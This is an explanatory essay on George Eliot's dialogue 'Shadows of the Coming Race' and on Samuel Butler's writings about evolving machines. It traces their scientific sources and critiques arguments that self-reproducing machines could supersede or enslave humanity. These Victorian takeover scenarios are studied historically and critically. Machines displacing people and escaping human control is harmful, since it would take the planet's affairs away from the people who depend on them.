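# George Eliot's "Shadows of the Coming Race" (1879) on machines superseding humanity

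## George Eliot and the science and fiction behind the chapter, 1851 to 1878

"Shadows of the Coming Race" is a short comic dialogue by the English novelist George Eliot (the pen name of Mary Ann Evans, 1819–1880). It is the seventeenth of eighteen chapters in her last book, *Impressions of Theophrastus Such* (1879). The narrator tells an optimistic friend that machines may one day repair and reproduce themselves, drive humanity out, and carry on the planet's business with nobody there to experience it. People now read the chapter mostly because of artificial intelligence. The Oxford critic Helen Small (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calls it "strikingly prescient", though she credits Eliot more with foreseeing how people would argue about such machines than with foreseeing the machines themselves.

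Eliot came to fiction in her late thirties, after working in philosophy and journalism. She had been a fierce evangelical as a girl. Murray (2026) recounts in *George Eliot is best known for Middlemarch* that in her twenties she gave up the miraculous parts of the Bible and came to see human relationships as the basis of morality. She translated two of the German books that encouraged this kind of change. David Friedrich Strauss's *The Life of Jesus* (1846) treats the Gospel miracles as myth, and Ludwig Feuerbach's *The Essence of Christianity* (1854) treats God as a projection of human qualities. In 1851 she moved to London, where for about two years she did most of the editing of the *Westminster Review*, a quarterly for religious and political radicals. The job put her among people trying to explain life, mind and society by natural causes.

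One of them, Herbert Spencer, who was building a philosophy on evolution before Darwin published, became a close friend. Another, George Henry Lewes, was a critic who became a physiologist and psychologist. He and Eliot lived together from 1854 until his death but did not marry because he already had a wife. Each shaped the other's ideas about the mind. *Babbage Meets Darwin* (Taylor and Dorin, 2020) reports that Eliot read Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* within days of its publication in November 1859. By the late 1860s she knew the Darwin family.

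She had also written science fiction before. In "The Lifted Veil" (1859), Latimer recovers from an illness to find that he can see the future and hear other people's minds. He hates hearing their thoughts, which reach him as "a roar of sound where others find perfect stillness". Near the end, a scientist friend transfuses his own blood into a maid who has just died, and she revives for long enough to reveal that Latimer's wife means to poison him. As in the chapter twenty years later, Eliot took a real procedure one step beyond what anyone could do with it. In both works she also treated consciousness as noise. Theophrastus complains of "screaming consciousnesses" and expects a microphone that will pick up our follies as they "soliloquise or converse in our brains", much as Latimer hears other people's thoughts.

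### The book and its narrator

*Impressions* is a plotless collection of essays and character sketches by an invented author, Theophrastus Such, a middle-aged London bachelor whose one published work failed. His first name comes from the pupil of Aristotle who wrote the *Characters*, a set of sketches of human types, and most of his essays also dissect a type, such as the man surprised at his own originality or the too ready writer. The dialogue on machines comes between a chapter on respectable swindlers and one on hatred of the Jews. In it, Theophrastus argues with his friend Trost, whose name is German for "consolation". Eliot gave Theophrastus parts of her own Midlands childhood, but he is a character, and Trost tells him that he is a dilettante in science.

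Lewes sent the manuscript to the Edinburgh publisher John Blackwood on 21 November 1878. Small describes this as his last act as Eliot's literary agent; he was mortally ill and died nine days later. (Cross, Eliot's widower, gives the date of death as 28 November in *George Eliot's Life*, but the usual date is 30 November, which agrees with Small's count.) The letters that Cross printed show that the book nearly went unpublished. On 25 November Eliot told Blackwood that she wished to add a good deal but could finish nothing while Lewes was ill. By January she thought the writing "all trivial stuff", but she corrected the sheets because Lewes had wanted them in print. In March she proposed to suppress the book and remake it if she ever recovered the power. Blackwood argued against this, and in April she agreed to publish, partly because the book held some things she wanted "to get said". It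 appeared in May 1879, and a third edition was selling briskly by the middle of July.

### Darwin's evolution and Spencer's

Theophrastus draws on two theories of evolution and moves from one to the other without saying so. Darwin's natural selection requires offspring that differ from one another, pass on their differences, and are more numerous than their surroundings can support. Those whose traits suit their surroundings leave more descendants, so the population changes over many generations without anyone intending it.

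In July 1860 the American botanist Asa Gray used boats to explain natural selection to magazine readers. Taylor and Dorin think this may be the first published comparison between the evolution of living things and that of technology. In Gray's example, owners fit new rigs or rudders to old boats and people choose the best sorts for each use. The primordial boat gradually becomes the scow, the skiff and the sloop, while the intermediate forms die out. Gray had to add the condition "If boats could engender", because people do all the copying and choosing of real boats. Theophrastus imagines a machine that can reproduce, gathering its own materials and multiplying "by some process of fission or budding", so natural selection can work on it as it works on pigeons.

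Spencer's theory of evolution was broader and vaguer than Darwin's. In *First Principles* (1862) he described one process at work in stars, animals, languages and societies. Matter gathers into aggregates as its motion disperses, and each aggregate changes from loosely connected and uniform to closely connected and varied. Aggregates last if their internal movements stay balanced against outside forces, and otherwise break up. Two years later he coined the phrase "survival of the fittest" for Darwin's process. Theophrastus combines the two ideas when he defines the fittest as whatever is "composed of the most persistent groups of movements" and most able to take in new ones. That definition requires neither life nor feeling, so an engine may well be fitter than a man. This lets Eliot bring machines into the struggle for existence without giving them minds.

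Spencer also believed, more firmly than Darwin, that children inherit habits their parents acquired, so powers that a population stops using should weaken over generations. This idea is the source of the "pale, pulpy" people whom Theophrastus foresees after machines have taken over their work.

The vision looks Darwinian but may have an older source. Small reports that the critic Ian Duncan traces it more to the hypothesis, running from the philosopher Herder to the anatomist Richard Owen and the physicist John Tyndall, that life is continuous with the formation of minerals at the molecular level. Tyndall wanted to join the living to the non-living. In Duncan's reading, Theophrastus overturns that attempt by letting evolution leave living matter behind. The text supports Duncan here, since Theophrastus talks constantly of "molecular movements" and compares his future machines to minerals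 changing in the earth's crust.

### Huxley's steam-whistle and Lewes's reply

Neither theory of evolution implies that consciousness is useless. Theophrastus needed the automaton theory for that claim. This theory, now called epiphenomenalism, holds that consciousness accompanies the workings of the body but causes nothing. Its best-known Victorian advocate was the biologist T. H. Huxley, who set it out in a lecture at Belfast in 1874.

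Huxley (1874), in *On the Hypothesis that Animals Are Automata, and Its History*, began with the seventeenth-century discovery that some actions of the living body are mechanical. He then described experiments on frogs. A frog whose spinal cord has been cut will still wipe acid off its skin with its foot, and a frog without the front part of its brain, placed on a slowly tilting hand, will climb to keep its balance. If such well-aimed movements need no consciousness, Huxley reasoned, then in an intact animal consciousness may be present without causing any movement. He compared it to a locomotive's steam-whistle, which sounds when the engine runs but has no influence on the machinery. He extended the argument to people, writing that what applies to brutes "holds equally good of men" (quoted in Humanist Perspectives' *The Darwinian Mind*).

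Huxley's inference has two gaps. A healthy frog might still use consciousness even if a damaged one can manage without it, and Huxley had no way of knowing that the damaged frog felt nothing. Lewes pressed the second point. He had long held that the spinal cord has its own sensibility, so he did not consider the frog unfeeling machinery.

Lewes gave his full answer in a long essay on animal automatism in *The Physical Basis of Mind* (1877). He granted that every movement of an animal obeys mechanical laws but denied that this makes the animal a machine, since an organism grows, feels, and changes its responses with experience. He held that a feeling and its nervous process are one event, which we know from inside as feeling and from outside as matter in motion. If so, whatever the nervous process causes, the feeling causes too, and it is wrong to compare feeling to a steam engine's whistle,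 which does nothing to drive the engine. In a dispute that is still unresolved, a defender of Huxley could answer that this makes feeling a cause in name only, since the physical description still provides the whole explanation.

So Eliot lived with a man who had argued against the automaton theory. About a year after Lewes published his case, she had Theophrastus state the theory in its crudest form, with consciousness as "an idle parasite on the grand sequence of things". He presents it as something he has "been given to understand", that is, as something experts have told him. *The Poetry of Conscious Automatism* (2024), which reads the chapter beside Lewes's book, proposes that Huxley's theory did less to diminish consciousness than to move it from science to literature. This seems right at least in Eliot's case, because if feeling makes no difference to what happens, a physiologist can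 leave it out of the explanation, and asking what is missing is left to a novelist.

### The novel behind the title

Eliot's title alludes to *The Coming Race*, a novel by the politician and writer Edward Bulwer-Lytton. Blackwood, also Eliot's publisher, brought it out anonymously in May 1871 and printed four more impressions that year. It sold so well that readers at first took Samuel Butler's *Erewhon* (1872), which has chapters on evolving machines, for a sequel.

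The narrator of Bulwer-Lytton's novel climbs down a chasm in a mine and finds an underground civilisation, the Vril-ya, whose ancestors fled below to escape a flood. They command a fluid called vril, which heals, powers machinery and kills. A few of their children could destroy a city with it. Their women are larger and stronger than their men and do the courting. The plot centres on two who fall in love with the narrator, though the Vril-ya would rather kill him than allow a match. One of the two flies him back up the chasm. He ends by warning that the Vril-ya will some day run out of room, come up, and destroy mankind if they have to. Bulwer-Lytton told his friend John Forster that vril stood for electricity, in uses "as yet only dimly guessed", and that he wanted a race which "would not amalgamate with, but destroy us".

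Eliot kept the threat of a race that supersedes humanity but replaced Bulwer-Lytton's Vril-ya with machines. The Vril-ya are still people who talk, marry, and have a religion, and the visitor's trouble is that they find him inferior. Theophrastus asks whether the creatures who supersede us will be "steely organisms", and in his account they have no consciousness, so they cannot look down on us.

The "shadows" of the title may also have a source. In the first paragraph of his lecture on automata, Huxley calls early hints of a scientific idea "the shadows which coming truth casts forward". Eliot may have combined this phrase with Bulwer-Lytton's title as a joke. But the image of coming events casting their shadows before them had been in use since Thomas Campbell's poem of 1802, so the resemblance to Huxley may be accidental.

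### The instruments

The machines that frighten Theophrastus are real. The first is a machine at the Bank of England that weighs gold sovereigns, which he calls a "shrewd implacable little steel Rhadamanthus", after the judge of the dead in Greek myth. It lifts each coin, balances it for an instant, and sends it to one side or the other depending on whether it weighs enough. William Cotton of the Bank invented it, and the engineers Napier & Son built it. Small dates the prototype to 1842, its introduction at the Bank to 1851 and its regular use to 1866. The machine was no longer new by 1878, and Theophrastus was repeating a well-worn example.

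The other devices measure things the senses cannot detect. A thermopile is a stack of junctions between two metals. When one face is warmer than the other, a current flows and moves a needle. The tasimeter, which Thomas Edison built in 1878 and took to Wyoming for that July's solar eclipse, was meant to be even more sensitive. Heat expands a strip of hard rubber, which presses on a carbon button and changes its electrical resistance. The "pointing needles" that register "your and my quickness" sound like the apparatus physiologists had begun using to time human reactions. Shuttleworth (2024), in *George Eliot among the Machines*, describes Eliot's visits to laboratories that used such self-recording machines, and the belief of the time that they could trace even thought and emotion.

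Eliot and Lewes were keeping up with new inventions in 1878. In January Eliot asked a friend's opinion of the phonograph, "which can report gentlemen's bad speeches with all their stammering". Lewes noted in his diary for 21 March that he and Eliot had gone to the Telephone office for a demonstration.

These gadgets help to date the chapter. Taylor and Dorin put the writing of the book two years after Lewes began his *Problems of Life and Mind* in 1867, which would mean 1869, about nine years too early. Theophrastus mentions a microphone that detects "the cadence of the fly's foot on the ceiling". The Spectator of 25 May 1878 reported that, through David Hughes's microphone, a fly walking on the plate sounded as loud as a horse and its breathing was almost like an elephant's trumpeting. The same article speculated about hearing starlight strike a spectroscope, and Trost, too, looks forward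 to machines "which yield a response to the fixed stars". Hughes was by then quarrelling with Edison over who had invented the microphone, and according to The Engineer's *July 1878 the invention of the microphone* he dated his own device to 1866, but Eliot could not have learned of the fly any earlier from a private claim to priority.

The tasimeter points to the same year, so the list of instruments dates from between about May 1878 and 21 November, when the manuscript left the house. But Eliot was correcting proofs until March 1879 and could have added a phrase then, though she asked Blackwood to print a notice that he had held the manuscript since the previous year. The instruments also date only the paragraph in which they occur, and she could have drafted other parts of the dialogue earlier.

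Shuttleworth argues that by the "machine for drawing the right conclusion" Eliot had in mind the "logical piano" of William Stanley Jevons, an economist and logician at Manchester. History of Information's *William Stanley Jevons Constructs the First Logic Machine* dates its construction to between 1866 and 1870. According to Computer History Museum's *Logical Piano Lessons*, Jevons designed the machine, hired a clockmaker to build it, and went to the workshop almost every day because he did not trust the man to get it right. It had a keyboard and a display of every possible combination of up to four terms and their negatives. The terms "man" and "mortal", for example, give four combinations: mortal man, man not mortal, mortal thing not a man, and thing neither man nor mortal. When the user keys in "all men are mortal", the machine removes "man not mortal". Further premises remove further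 combinations, and whatever stays on display is what the premises allow. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *William Stanley Jevons as polymath* (2026), Jevons wrote that mind seems able to create "its own rival in the wheels and levers of an insensible machine", and a rival without sensation is very nearly Theophrastus's subject.

The best evidence for Shuttleworth's view is a letter from Lewes to Clement Mansfield Ingleby of 12 October 1871, which shows that the household was discussing Jevons's machine seven years before the chapter. Lewes thought the machine proved his own case about "the vanity of the mere syllogistic form". He told Ingleby that a syllogism is a mill, and that "all depends on what is put into it to be ground". From the premises that every man is a stone and every stone is a carrot, it follows validly that every man is a carrot. Theophrastus makes the same complaint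 as a joke when he says that the machine for conclusions will "doubtless by-and-by be improved into an automaton for finding true premises". He never names Jevons, so the identification remains an inference, but the joke fits Jevons's machine exactly.

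## What the chapter argues, step by step

Lewes's warning about syllogisms, that everything depends on what goes into the mill, applies to Theophrastus too. At the end of the dialogue he calls his case "well argued from the premises", and Trost immediately asks whose premises they are. The case itself comes out piecemeal over several speeches, with insults and a fish in between. In logical order it runs:

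1. Machines already judge some things more exactly than people do.
2. By Trost's own account, machines need less and less tending as they improve.
3. Every invention brings into play conditions that its inventor did not foresee, so a machine may come to feed, repair and reproduce itself, by design or by accident.
4. Meanwhile people decline, most of them from idleness and the clever ones from overstrain.
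5. Consciousness does no work, so lacking it is no handicap to a machine.
6. Natural selection then removes us.

What remains is a planet full of intricate activity that nobody experiences.

### Can machines do without us?

Theophrastus begins with the sight of people in filthy jobs, which depresses him. Trost assures him that "all this will soon be done by machinery", but Theophrastus takes the consolation as a threat, because he thinks some people are fit only for the humbler jobs. He adds that many people educated for the exalted jobs do them carelessly, so a machine need not be brilliant to replace them.

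This is a better starting point than the instruments he lists next. The Bank of England's coin-weigher checks one thing against a standard people have set, and from there he jumps to machines that do "more than everything" we have ever done. Small's objection is that he treats success in one confined task as grounds for predicting success in far more complex ones. The objection is fair, but his point about careless professionals still holds.

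Trost answers that machines are "the slaves of our race". People have to build them, supply them with material and read their results, and a new machine often needs attendants with keener faculties than the old one did. As he puts it, "When we cease, they cease." He also calls instruments "deaf and dumb bringers of reports which we decipher". The swing of a thermopile's needle measures heat only because somebody knows what the needle is for. On this view, a machine's work is an extension of ours, so it can no more supersede us than a telescope can supersede astronomers.

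Theophrastus answers only the point about upkeep. He has heard Trost "contend" that better machines need less tending, and he asks how Trost knows that the need will not fall to nothing. Trost angrily denies having said this and says his claim was that humanity "will and must act as a nervous centre" to the machinery. But his own example undermines his denial, because he imagines clearing all the refuse of London with "the occasional pressure of a brass button", which is hardly any tending. He could have replied that pressing the button is what matters, since whoever presses it decides whether the work happens. That would have been a stronger position, because it concerns who is in charge and not how much labour people put in, but Trost only says "must" and never argues for it.

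Theophrastus offers no mechanism for the self-reproducing machine beyond "some process of fission or budding", and he says it might come about "either by man's contrivance or as an unforeseen result". The accidental route is much less plausible. Inventions do have unforeseen effects, but a machine that finds its own materials and copies itself needs many parts to work together, and an accident is unlikely to supply them all. Natural selection can build intricate organs out of small improvements, but only in things that already reproduce, so it cannot explain the first self-reproducing machine.

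Human contrivance is more plausible, and it does not require budding. In *Shadows of the Coming Race 1879*, a discussion of the chapter on the web forum LessWrong, one reader points out that machines could run the mines and factories that produce more machines. The reader finds this an odd oversight, since Victorian factories already used machines to make machines. The point makes Theophrastus's case easier, because no single machine needs all the capacities of an animal as long as the whole system can manage without people.

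Theophrastus challenges Trost to "show me why" there should not at length be such a machine. The challenge works against Trost because he had asserted an impossibility ("How then can machines supersede us?") and so has to give a reason for it, even though the person who should normally give support is the one making the claim, here Theophrastus. But the challenge establishes only that such a machine is possible, not that it is likely, since failing to think of an obstacle is poor evidence that something will happen. Theophrastus also gives no date more precise than "a thousand years or so".

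### The parliament of machines and the "idle parasite"

Trost thinks people are needed for judgement as well as upkeep. Theophrastus responds to the point about judgement by imagining a parliament whose honourable members are instruments. One is "a remote descendant of the Voltaic family", the family of the electric battery. The member opposite comes from the "edge-tool race", the cutting machines that pare iron at Sheffield. The first discharges a current at the second, "entirely without animosity", instead of making a speech. The current alters the Estimates, the government's spending plans put before the House of Commons, and that change mechanically alters the Funds.

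To Victorians, the Funds were government stock, and they were "sensitive" because their price moved sharply on news. The joke depends on this sense of the word, since a price already responds to events without feeling anything, and Theophrastus imagines a whole state that works the same way. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion takes the Funds to be pools of public money and cannot see why anyone would call them sensitive.

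He then states the underlying principle that a machine is "perfectly educated" once it has "the suitable molecular adjustments", which work just as well without consciousness. Following the automaton theory, he calls consciousness an "idle parasite". The Spectator of 21 November 1874 had explained that on this theory consciousness "falls into the popular error of supposing itself to be essential" to the body's movements. Theophrastus later mocks a consciousness that "imagined itself moving its mover".

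"Parasite" is the wrong word, though. A parasite harms its host, and if consciousness causes nothing, it can't do harm. Theophrastus is inconsistent about this. At one point he says the machines are "none the less tremendously potent" for lacking consciousness, which makes the lack harmless. Elsewhere he calls the lack an "immense advantage" and consciousness a "futile cargo", like a fowl screeching upside down from a horseman's saddle. Only the claim that the lack is harmless follows from the automaton theory, and his argument needs only that claim.

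The best test of that claim from the time came two months after the manuscript went to Blackwood, when the American psychologist William James (1879), in *Are We Automata?*, argued that consciousness must have some effect because it has evolved as useful organs do. His most striking evidence was that harmful things such as burns and suffocation hurt, while beneficial things such as food and rest are pleasant. If feelings had no effect on behaviour, an animal that enjoyed being burned would flee fire just as fast as one that suffered, so natural selection could not favour the one that suffered. A defender of the automaton theory can reply that feeling comes unavoidably with nerve processes that selection favoured for other reasons. This may explain why we feel at all, but it explains much less well why our feelings match what is good or bad for us.

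James also thought that a nervous system can either react infallibly to a few things, as a beheaded frog's legs do to acid, or respond to countless slight differences and be as unreliable as dice. Consciousness, he proposed, loads the dice by picking out the responses that serve the animal's interests. If he is right, the machines Theophrastus imagines would have to be conscious to be both infallible and as versatile as human speech.

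But James conceded that the brain's instability might be compatible with actions that are appropriate on average. In about 1867 Alfred Marshall, later a famous economist, had described a rival design to a Cambridge discussion club, a machine with a brain of wheels. Whenever two wheels turned together, a band joining them tightened, so that the motion of one would later tend to move the other. According to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, he also explained how such a machine could learn from the good or bad results of its actions. In principle, it could come to favor useful actions without any help from feeling. Marshall's paper was not printed until 1994, so Eliot is unlikely to have known of it.

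James and Theophrastus nearly agree that consciousness accompanies hesitation. James observed that consciousness is most intense when we hesitate, as before a dangerous leap, and faintest when we act quickly and surely. Theophrastus calls consciousness "a mere stumbling of our organisms on their way to unconscious perfection". James thought consciousness does its work during the hesitation, whereas Theophrastus considers the hesitation a defect that better machinery will not have.

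### The carp and the decline of humanity

Trost also replies that machines will give us more to think about. Minds free of drudgery will enjoy the "exact sequences and high speculations" that delicate instruments prompt, including readings of the "spiral vortices" that lie behind epic poems. (Small connects the vortices with a theory of the time that explained matter by vortex motion.) The example is silly, but it illustrates a serious argument that each new instrument raises questions nobody could ask before, so the supply of intellectual work has no obvious limit. Trost tells the narrator that exhausting it would take aeons and "understandings considerably stronger than yours".

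Trost does not explain why people should get this work if machines can also think. His remark about stronger understandings weakens his case, because Theophrastus has worried from the start about people who are not fit for the highest tasks, and Trost has just told him that he is one of them.

Theophrastus agrees, and says that being nearer the human average than Trost may make him better at imagining what will become of average people. He compares himself to a carp. Fish, he supposes, have fewer false expectations about each other than we have about them, which is why anglers are always surprised when fish refuse the bait. He adds that the more energy a creature has, the harder it finds it to conceive its own death, so a "reflective and experienced carp" can picture the end of its kind when Trost cannot.

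This is reasonable evidence about what most people would make of a lifetime of leisure and astronomy, but not about what machines will do. If temperament explains Trost's confidence, it explains Theophrastus's gloom equally well. Theophrastus recognises this problem in the book's opening chapter, where he says that personal discontent misleads us as much as self-satisfaction, and that neither "the rose-coloured glass" nor the indigo shows things in their true colours.

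In describing humanity's decline, he compares people to the characters in fables who must keep demons supplied with work, which the demons finish too soon. Most people become "pale, pulpy, and cretinous" and have few, sickly children. The clever last longer, but Trost's inexhaustible store of work eventually kills them, because they wear out their nerves trying to follow what the machines reveal.

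Theophrastus's argument depends on Spencer's idea that habits are inherited, which biologists have since given up, rather than on natural selection. If idle people have a "scanty" offspring, anyone who stays vigorous will leave more descendants, so selection ought to work against the decline. Butler's *Erewhon* had already offered a version closer to Darwin, in which machines make strong and weak people so nearly equal that selection no longer keeps the body in good order.

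The argument also has a timing problem. The decline sets in "long before" machines can reproduce, and until they can, Trost is right that they depend on us. If people lose the ability to mend machines before machines can mend themselves, both come to a stop. *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (Taylor and Dorin, 2018) describes a story in which this happens, E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909). Its enfeebled people live underground in the care of a single Machine, and everything collapses when the repair apparatus itself breaks down. Theophrastus seems to have noticed the difficulty, since he has a few "rare inventors, calculators, and speculators" remain capable. But these are the same people whose nerves are going to give way, so the argument works only if they break down after they have built machines that can maintain themselves.

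### Why "must"?

Once machines can reproduce, Theophrastus says, natural selection "must drive men altogether out of the field". Small complains that Theophrastus moves too quickly from processes nobody can know about to an emphatic statement of their consequences. The "must" applies only if self-reproducing machines arrive, so he has not simply turned a possibility into a certainty, but it is also doubtful that such machines would have to drive men out.

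The biologist Richard Lewontin's 1978 statement of Darwin's theory, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection*, is about differences between individuals within one species, and people and machines are not one species. One kind of being can exterminate another, but if it does so by competition, both must need something scarce. Theophrastus never says what that is, and people and machines don't share a source of energy, since people eat food and machines burn coal.

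Darwin's own view makes the "must" look weaker still. In the *Origin* (1872 text, Darwin Online), he writes that competition is generally severest between closely allied forms, which have "nearly the same structure, constitution, and habits". Humans and steam engines are not closely allied. Distant forms can compete too, since Darwin also mentions that locusts compete with grass-eating quadrupeds. Machines that kept multiplying would need land, metal and fuel, and might leave too little for us. But Theophrastus has to add the assumption that they keep multiplying, and even then he can conclude only that machines might supersede us.

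He also leaves out variation, which Marshall had included. The descendants of Marshall's machine "may vary slightly", and those that are best at supplying themselves with fuel tend to last longest. The great merit of Theophrastus's machines, by contrast, is their "infallible exactness", and a machine that copied itself infallibly would produce no variation for selection to act on. He could reply that machines which already do everything better than we do don't need to improve, only to multiply. That would be enough for them to supersede us, but natural selection in Darwin's sense would then have very little to do with it, and the phrase would be there mainly to make the outcome sound like a law of nature.

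### Discussions with nobody to hear them

Theophrastus imagines the machines carrying on after we have gone. They are "blind and deaf as the inmost rock", yet they bring about changes as complicated as those of human language and its effects. He pictures "mute orations, mute rhapsodies, mute discussions", with no consciousness "even to enjoy the silence". The machines respond to one another's signals without hearing or meaning anything.

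That last joke undermines one of his own arguments. Earlier he counted it an "immense advantage" to clear the planet of screaming consciousnesses, but now nobody is left to have the advantage. James made the same point seriously when he wrote that words like "use" and "advantage" "find no application in a world in which no consciousness exists". He remarked that a locomotive will take its train through an open drawbridge as readily as anywhere else. Likewise, the members of the parliament of machines can alter the Estimates with perfect logic, but no figure is better than any other if nothing matters to anyone. Trost's earlier remark about reports that need someone to decipher them applies here too, but unfortunately he only says "Absurd!" instead of repeating it.

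The claim that the machines will lack consciousness is the least secure part of the prediction. Huxley, as quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epiphenomenalism*, says that a frog's volition, if it has any, is only "a concomitant of the molecular changes in the brain". But Theophrastus gives his machines molecular adjustments as delicate as those behind human speech. If feeling accompanies such changes in us, it may accompany them in a machine too. Theophrastus says that our bodily adjustments merely "happened to be accompanied" by consciousness, and he gives no reason why the same should not happen in machines.

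He might answer that feeling requires living tissue, and he does point to minerals, which undergo elaborate changes in the earth's crust and presumably feel nothing, but minerals, unlike the machines, do not hold discussions. The automaton theory cannot settle the matter. It even rules out the obvious test, observing what the machine does, because a feeling that has no effects would not change the machine's behavior.

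Conscious machines could supersede us as thoroughly as unconscious ones. Even if Trost proved, with James, that animals need consciousness to act sensibly, machines might do the same tasks without it, as a locomotive moves without legs. Theophrastus runs together two predictions, that machines will replace us and that those machines will not be conscious, and the second could be false even if the first is true.

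### "Nobody really holds them"

Trost never identifies a faulty step. When Theophrastus says the supposition is logical, Trost asks "Whose premises?" and hopes they are not meant to be his. He has some reason to be suspicious, since Theophrastus began from something he claimed to have heard Trost say.

"Heaven forbid!" says Theophrastus. He compares the premises to germs "flying about in the air", some of which happened to settle and breed in his gloomy imagination. "Nobody really holds them," he adds, and they are as far from real belief as walking on one's head for a show is from running away from an explosion or hurrying to catch a train.

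So he judges belief by conduct, and by that standard the disclaimer fits the automaton theory best. Huxley had defended the theory in public, but people running from an explosion do not suppose that their fear plays no part in their running, though Huxley could reply that they would have run without it. The disclaimer fits the premises about machinery much less well. Trost sincerely expects machines to take over the drudgery, manufacturers were spending money on that expectation, and the coin-weigher was already in use at the Bank.

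Theophrastus does not say which premises he means. If he is disowning only the theory of consciousness, he loses his reason for thinking that machines can do without consciousness, but the worry about machines that need no tending remains. If he is disowning all of them, he gave the whole speech for show. Either way, he has not shown that the premises are false, since people can fail to believe something true. The chapter ends with his remark about catching the train, and Trost does not reply.

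## Samuel Butler's evolving machines and the charge that Eliot copied them, 1863 to 1880

Theophrastus says nobody holds his premises, but Samuel Butler had been publishing several of them since 1863. Butler (1835–1902) was a clergyman's son who refused ordination and went to New Zealand to farm sheep. He read the *Origin of Species* there soon after it came out and began writing about it for the *Press*, a Christchurch newspaper. Two of the articles, now among his *Canterbury Pieces*, take opposite sides on machines, and he later put both sides into his novel *Erewhon* (1872).

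The earlier article, "Darwin among the Machines", appeared on 13 June 1863, signed "Cellarius". Butler treats machines as a new kingdom of nature, following the mineral, the vegetable and the animal, with the lever as their common ancestor. He finds rudimentary organs in some of them, such as the little knob under the bowl of a tobacco pipe, which is what remains of a broad foot that once kept the hot bowl off the table. Unlike Theophrastus, he also explains what does the selecting. Usefulness to people has "played that part among machines which natural selection has performed" among animals and plants. People keep and improve whatever serves them, and so "we are ourselves creating our own successors". He ends by proposing to destroy every machine at once, and adds that if this is impossible, our slavery has already begun.

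Butler wrote "Lucubratio Ebria" (roughly, "drunken night-work") after his return to England in 1864, and the *Press* printed it on 29 July 1865. He claims to have had the idea over a late glass of whisky. He now argues that machines are extra limbs, and that "a previous correspondent of this paper", meaning himself, was mistaken to treat them as creatures that will triumph over us. In his account, a monkey began adding to its body when it learned to carry a stick, and man has kept adding until he is a "vertebrate machinate mammal" whose umbrella is an organ and whose railway train is a foot that five hundred people may own at once.

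This is the extension view, and Butler draws a conclusion from it that Trost never considers. If machines are limbs, some people have far more limbs than others. Only a rich man can attach part of a steamship to himself, so the Rothschilds are "the most astonishing organisms that the world has ever yet seen". Butler is joking about people's respect for money, but the joke raises a real difficulty for Trost's brass button. The machinery that clears London's refuse may well be an extension of whoever owns the button, but it is hardly an extension of the scavengers who have lost their jobs.

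Taylor and Dorin point out that a London paper, the *Reasoner*, printed Butler's enlarged version of his 1863 argument on 1 July 1865, four weeks before the *Press* printed his answer to it, so Butler had not simply changed his mind.

### "The Book of the Machines"

In *Erewhon*, Butler gives the two views to two writers in an imaginary country that has destroyed its machinery. One of them, a professor, wrote the treatise that led to the destruction. He fears the speed at which machines are improving rather than any existing machine, since machines have come so far in a few centuries while animals have hardly changed. He answers the objection that machines will always be servants by saying that a servant can become a master by degrees too small to notice, and that people already spend their lives tending engines. He also argues that people can't easily stop improving machines, because better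 ones are profitable. In his view, machines have taken advantage of people's "grovelling preference" for material comfort over the life of the spirit.

Another Erewhonian writer defends machines as extra limbs, much as Butler had done in "Lucubratio Ebria", but the professor wins the argument. After years of arguing over a mangle used by washerwomen, his countrymen destroy everything invented in the previous 271 years, including the mangle.

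Reviewers took these chapters for an attack on Darwin, and on 11 May 1872 Butler wrote to him to deny it. In the letter, published by the Darwin Correspondence Project as *From Samuel Butler 11 May 1872*, he calls the idea that machines will supplant the human race an "obviously absurd theory" that he had first developed "for mere fun". He put it into the novel to show how easily a little ingenuity and distortion can make an absurd proposition plausible, and his real target was "Butler's analogy". The letter's editors identify this as *The Analogy of Religion* (1736) by Joseph Butler, who had argued that nature and the Bible's account of divine government both came from God because they were alike. If the likeness between engines and animals can "prove" that engines will rule us, arguments from likeness are not worth much. Samuel Butler told Darwin that he had hidden this target because the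 book already contained as much heterodoxy as it could bear, because an explanation would have made the argument less plausible, and because a puzzle is more amusing without one.

How far to believe him is uncertain. He admired Darwin and had every reason to play the theory down to him, and writing three versions in nine years suggests more than mere fun. Atmore (2014), in *Notes on the argument-structure of Samuel Butler's 'Book of the machines'*, considers it debatable how seriously Butler expected readers to take the book. Taylor and Dorin assume that its characters speak for Butler, but he cannot have agreed with both the professor and the defender of machines, who contradict each other. If he favoured either, it was probably the defender. In his 1901 preface Butler wrote that the view of machines in his second *Press* article had led him to the theory of heredity in his *Life and Habit*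 (1877), a theory he took entirely seriously.

### Where Butler and Eliot differ

The largest difference is that Butler's machines may become conscious. The professor argues that nobody watching the young earth cool like a cinder would have expected consciousness to come of it, so nobody can rule out "some new phase of mind" in machines now. In the 1863 letter, the machines' minds enjoy "perpetual calm", free of jealousy, avarice and guilt, and people look up to them as moral superiors. Theophrastus admires the same calm in his parliament of instruments, but his instruments are calm because they have no minds. Nothing in Butler corresponds to Theophrastus's planet full of mute discussions. Butler was moving in the opposite direction, and in May 1880 he told a friend that "every molecule of matter is full of will and consciousness", according to his friend and biographer Jones (1919), in *Samuel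 Butler, Author of Erewhon*.

Eliot and Butler also describe machine reproduction differently. Theophrastus imagines a single machine that can feed itself and then divide or bud. Butler had joked in 1863 about "a fertile union between two steam engines", but in *Erewhon* he saw that no such union was necessary, because machines already make other machines. A complicated machine is more like a city whose parts have separate parentage than like a single animal. Machines need people's help to reproduce, but red clover needs the humble bee, and nobody denies that clover has a reproductive system. Butler has the professor concede that machines possess only "the germ" of such a system so far. Even so, his argument is much better than Eliot's. The LessWrong reader who wondered why Theophrastus overlooked factories was asking for an argument that Butler had published seven years before Eliot's chapter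 appeared.

The fate of humans depends on how the machines reproduce. Butler's machines need us to reproduce, as clover needs bees, so they have a reason to keep us. In 1863 Butler supposes that man will become to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man", and that man will be better off tame than wild. The professor also expects kind treatment but finds the prospect humiliating. Theophrastus's machines don't need people at all, and he expects natural selection to remove us.

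Eliot and Butler both foresee bodily decline, but they give the idea to opposite sides of the debate about machines. Theophrastus, the pessimist, predicts the "pale, pulpy" people. In *Erewhon*, the optimist who defends machines worries that they will shelter the weak from selection until the human body becomes "purely rudimentary". The worry is sensible for someone who thinks of machines as limbs, since a person who relies entirely on artificial limbs has little use for natural ones. *Babbage Meets Darwin* presents the passage simply as Butler's own fear, which obscures that it comes from the optimist.

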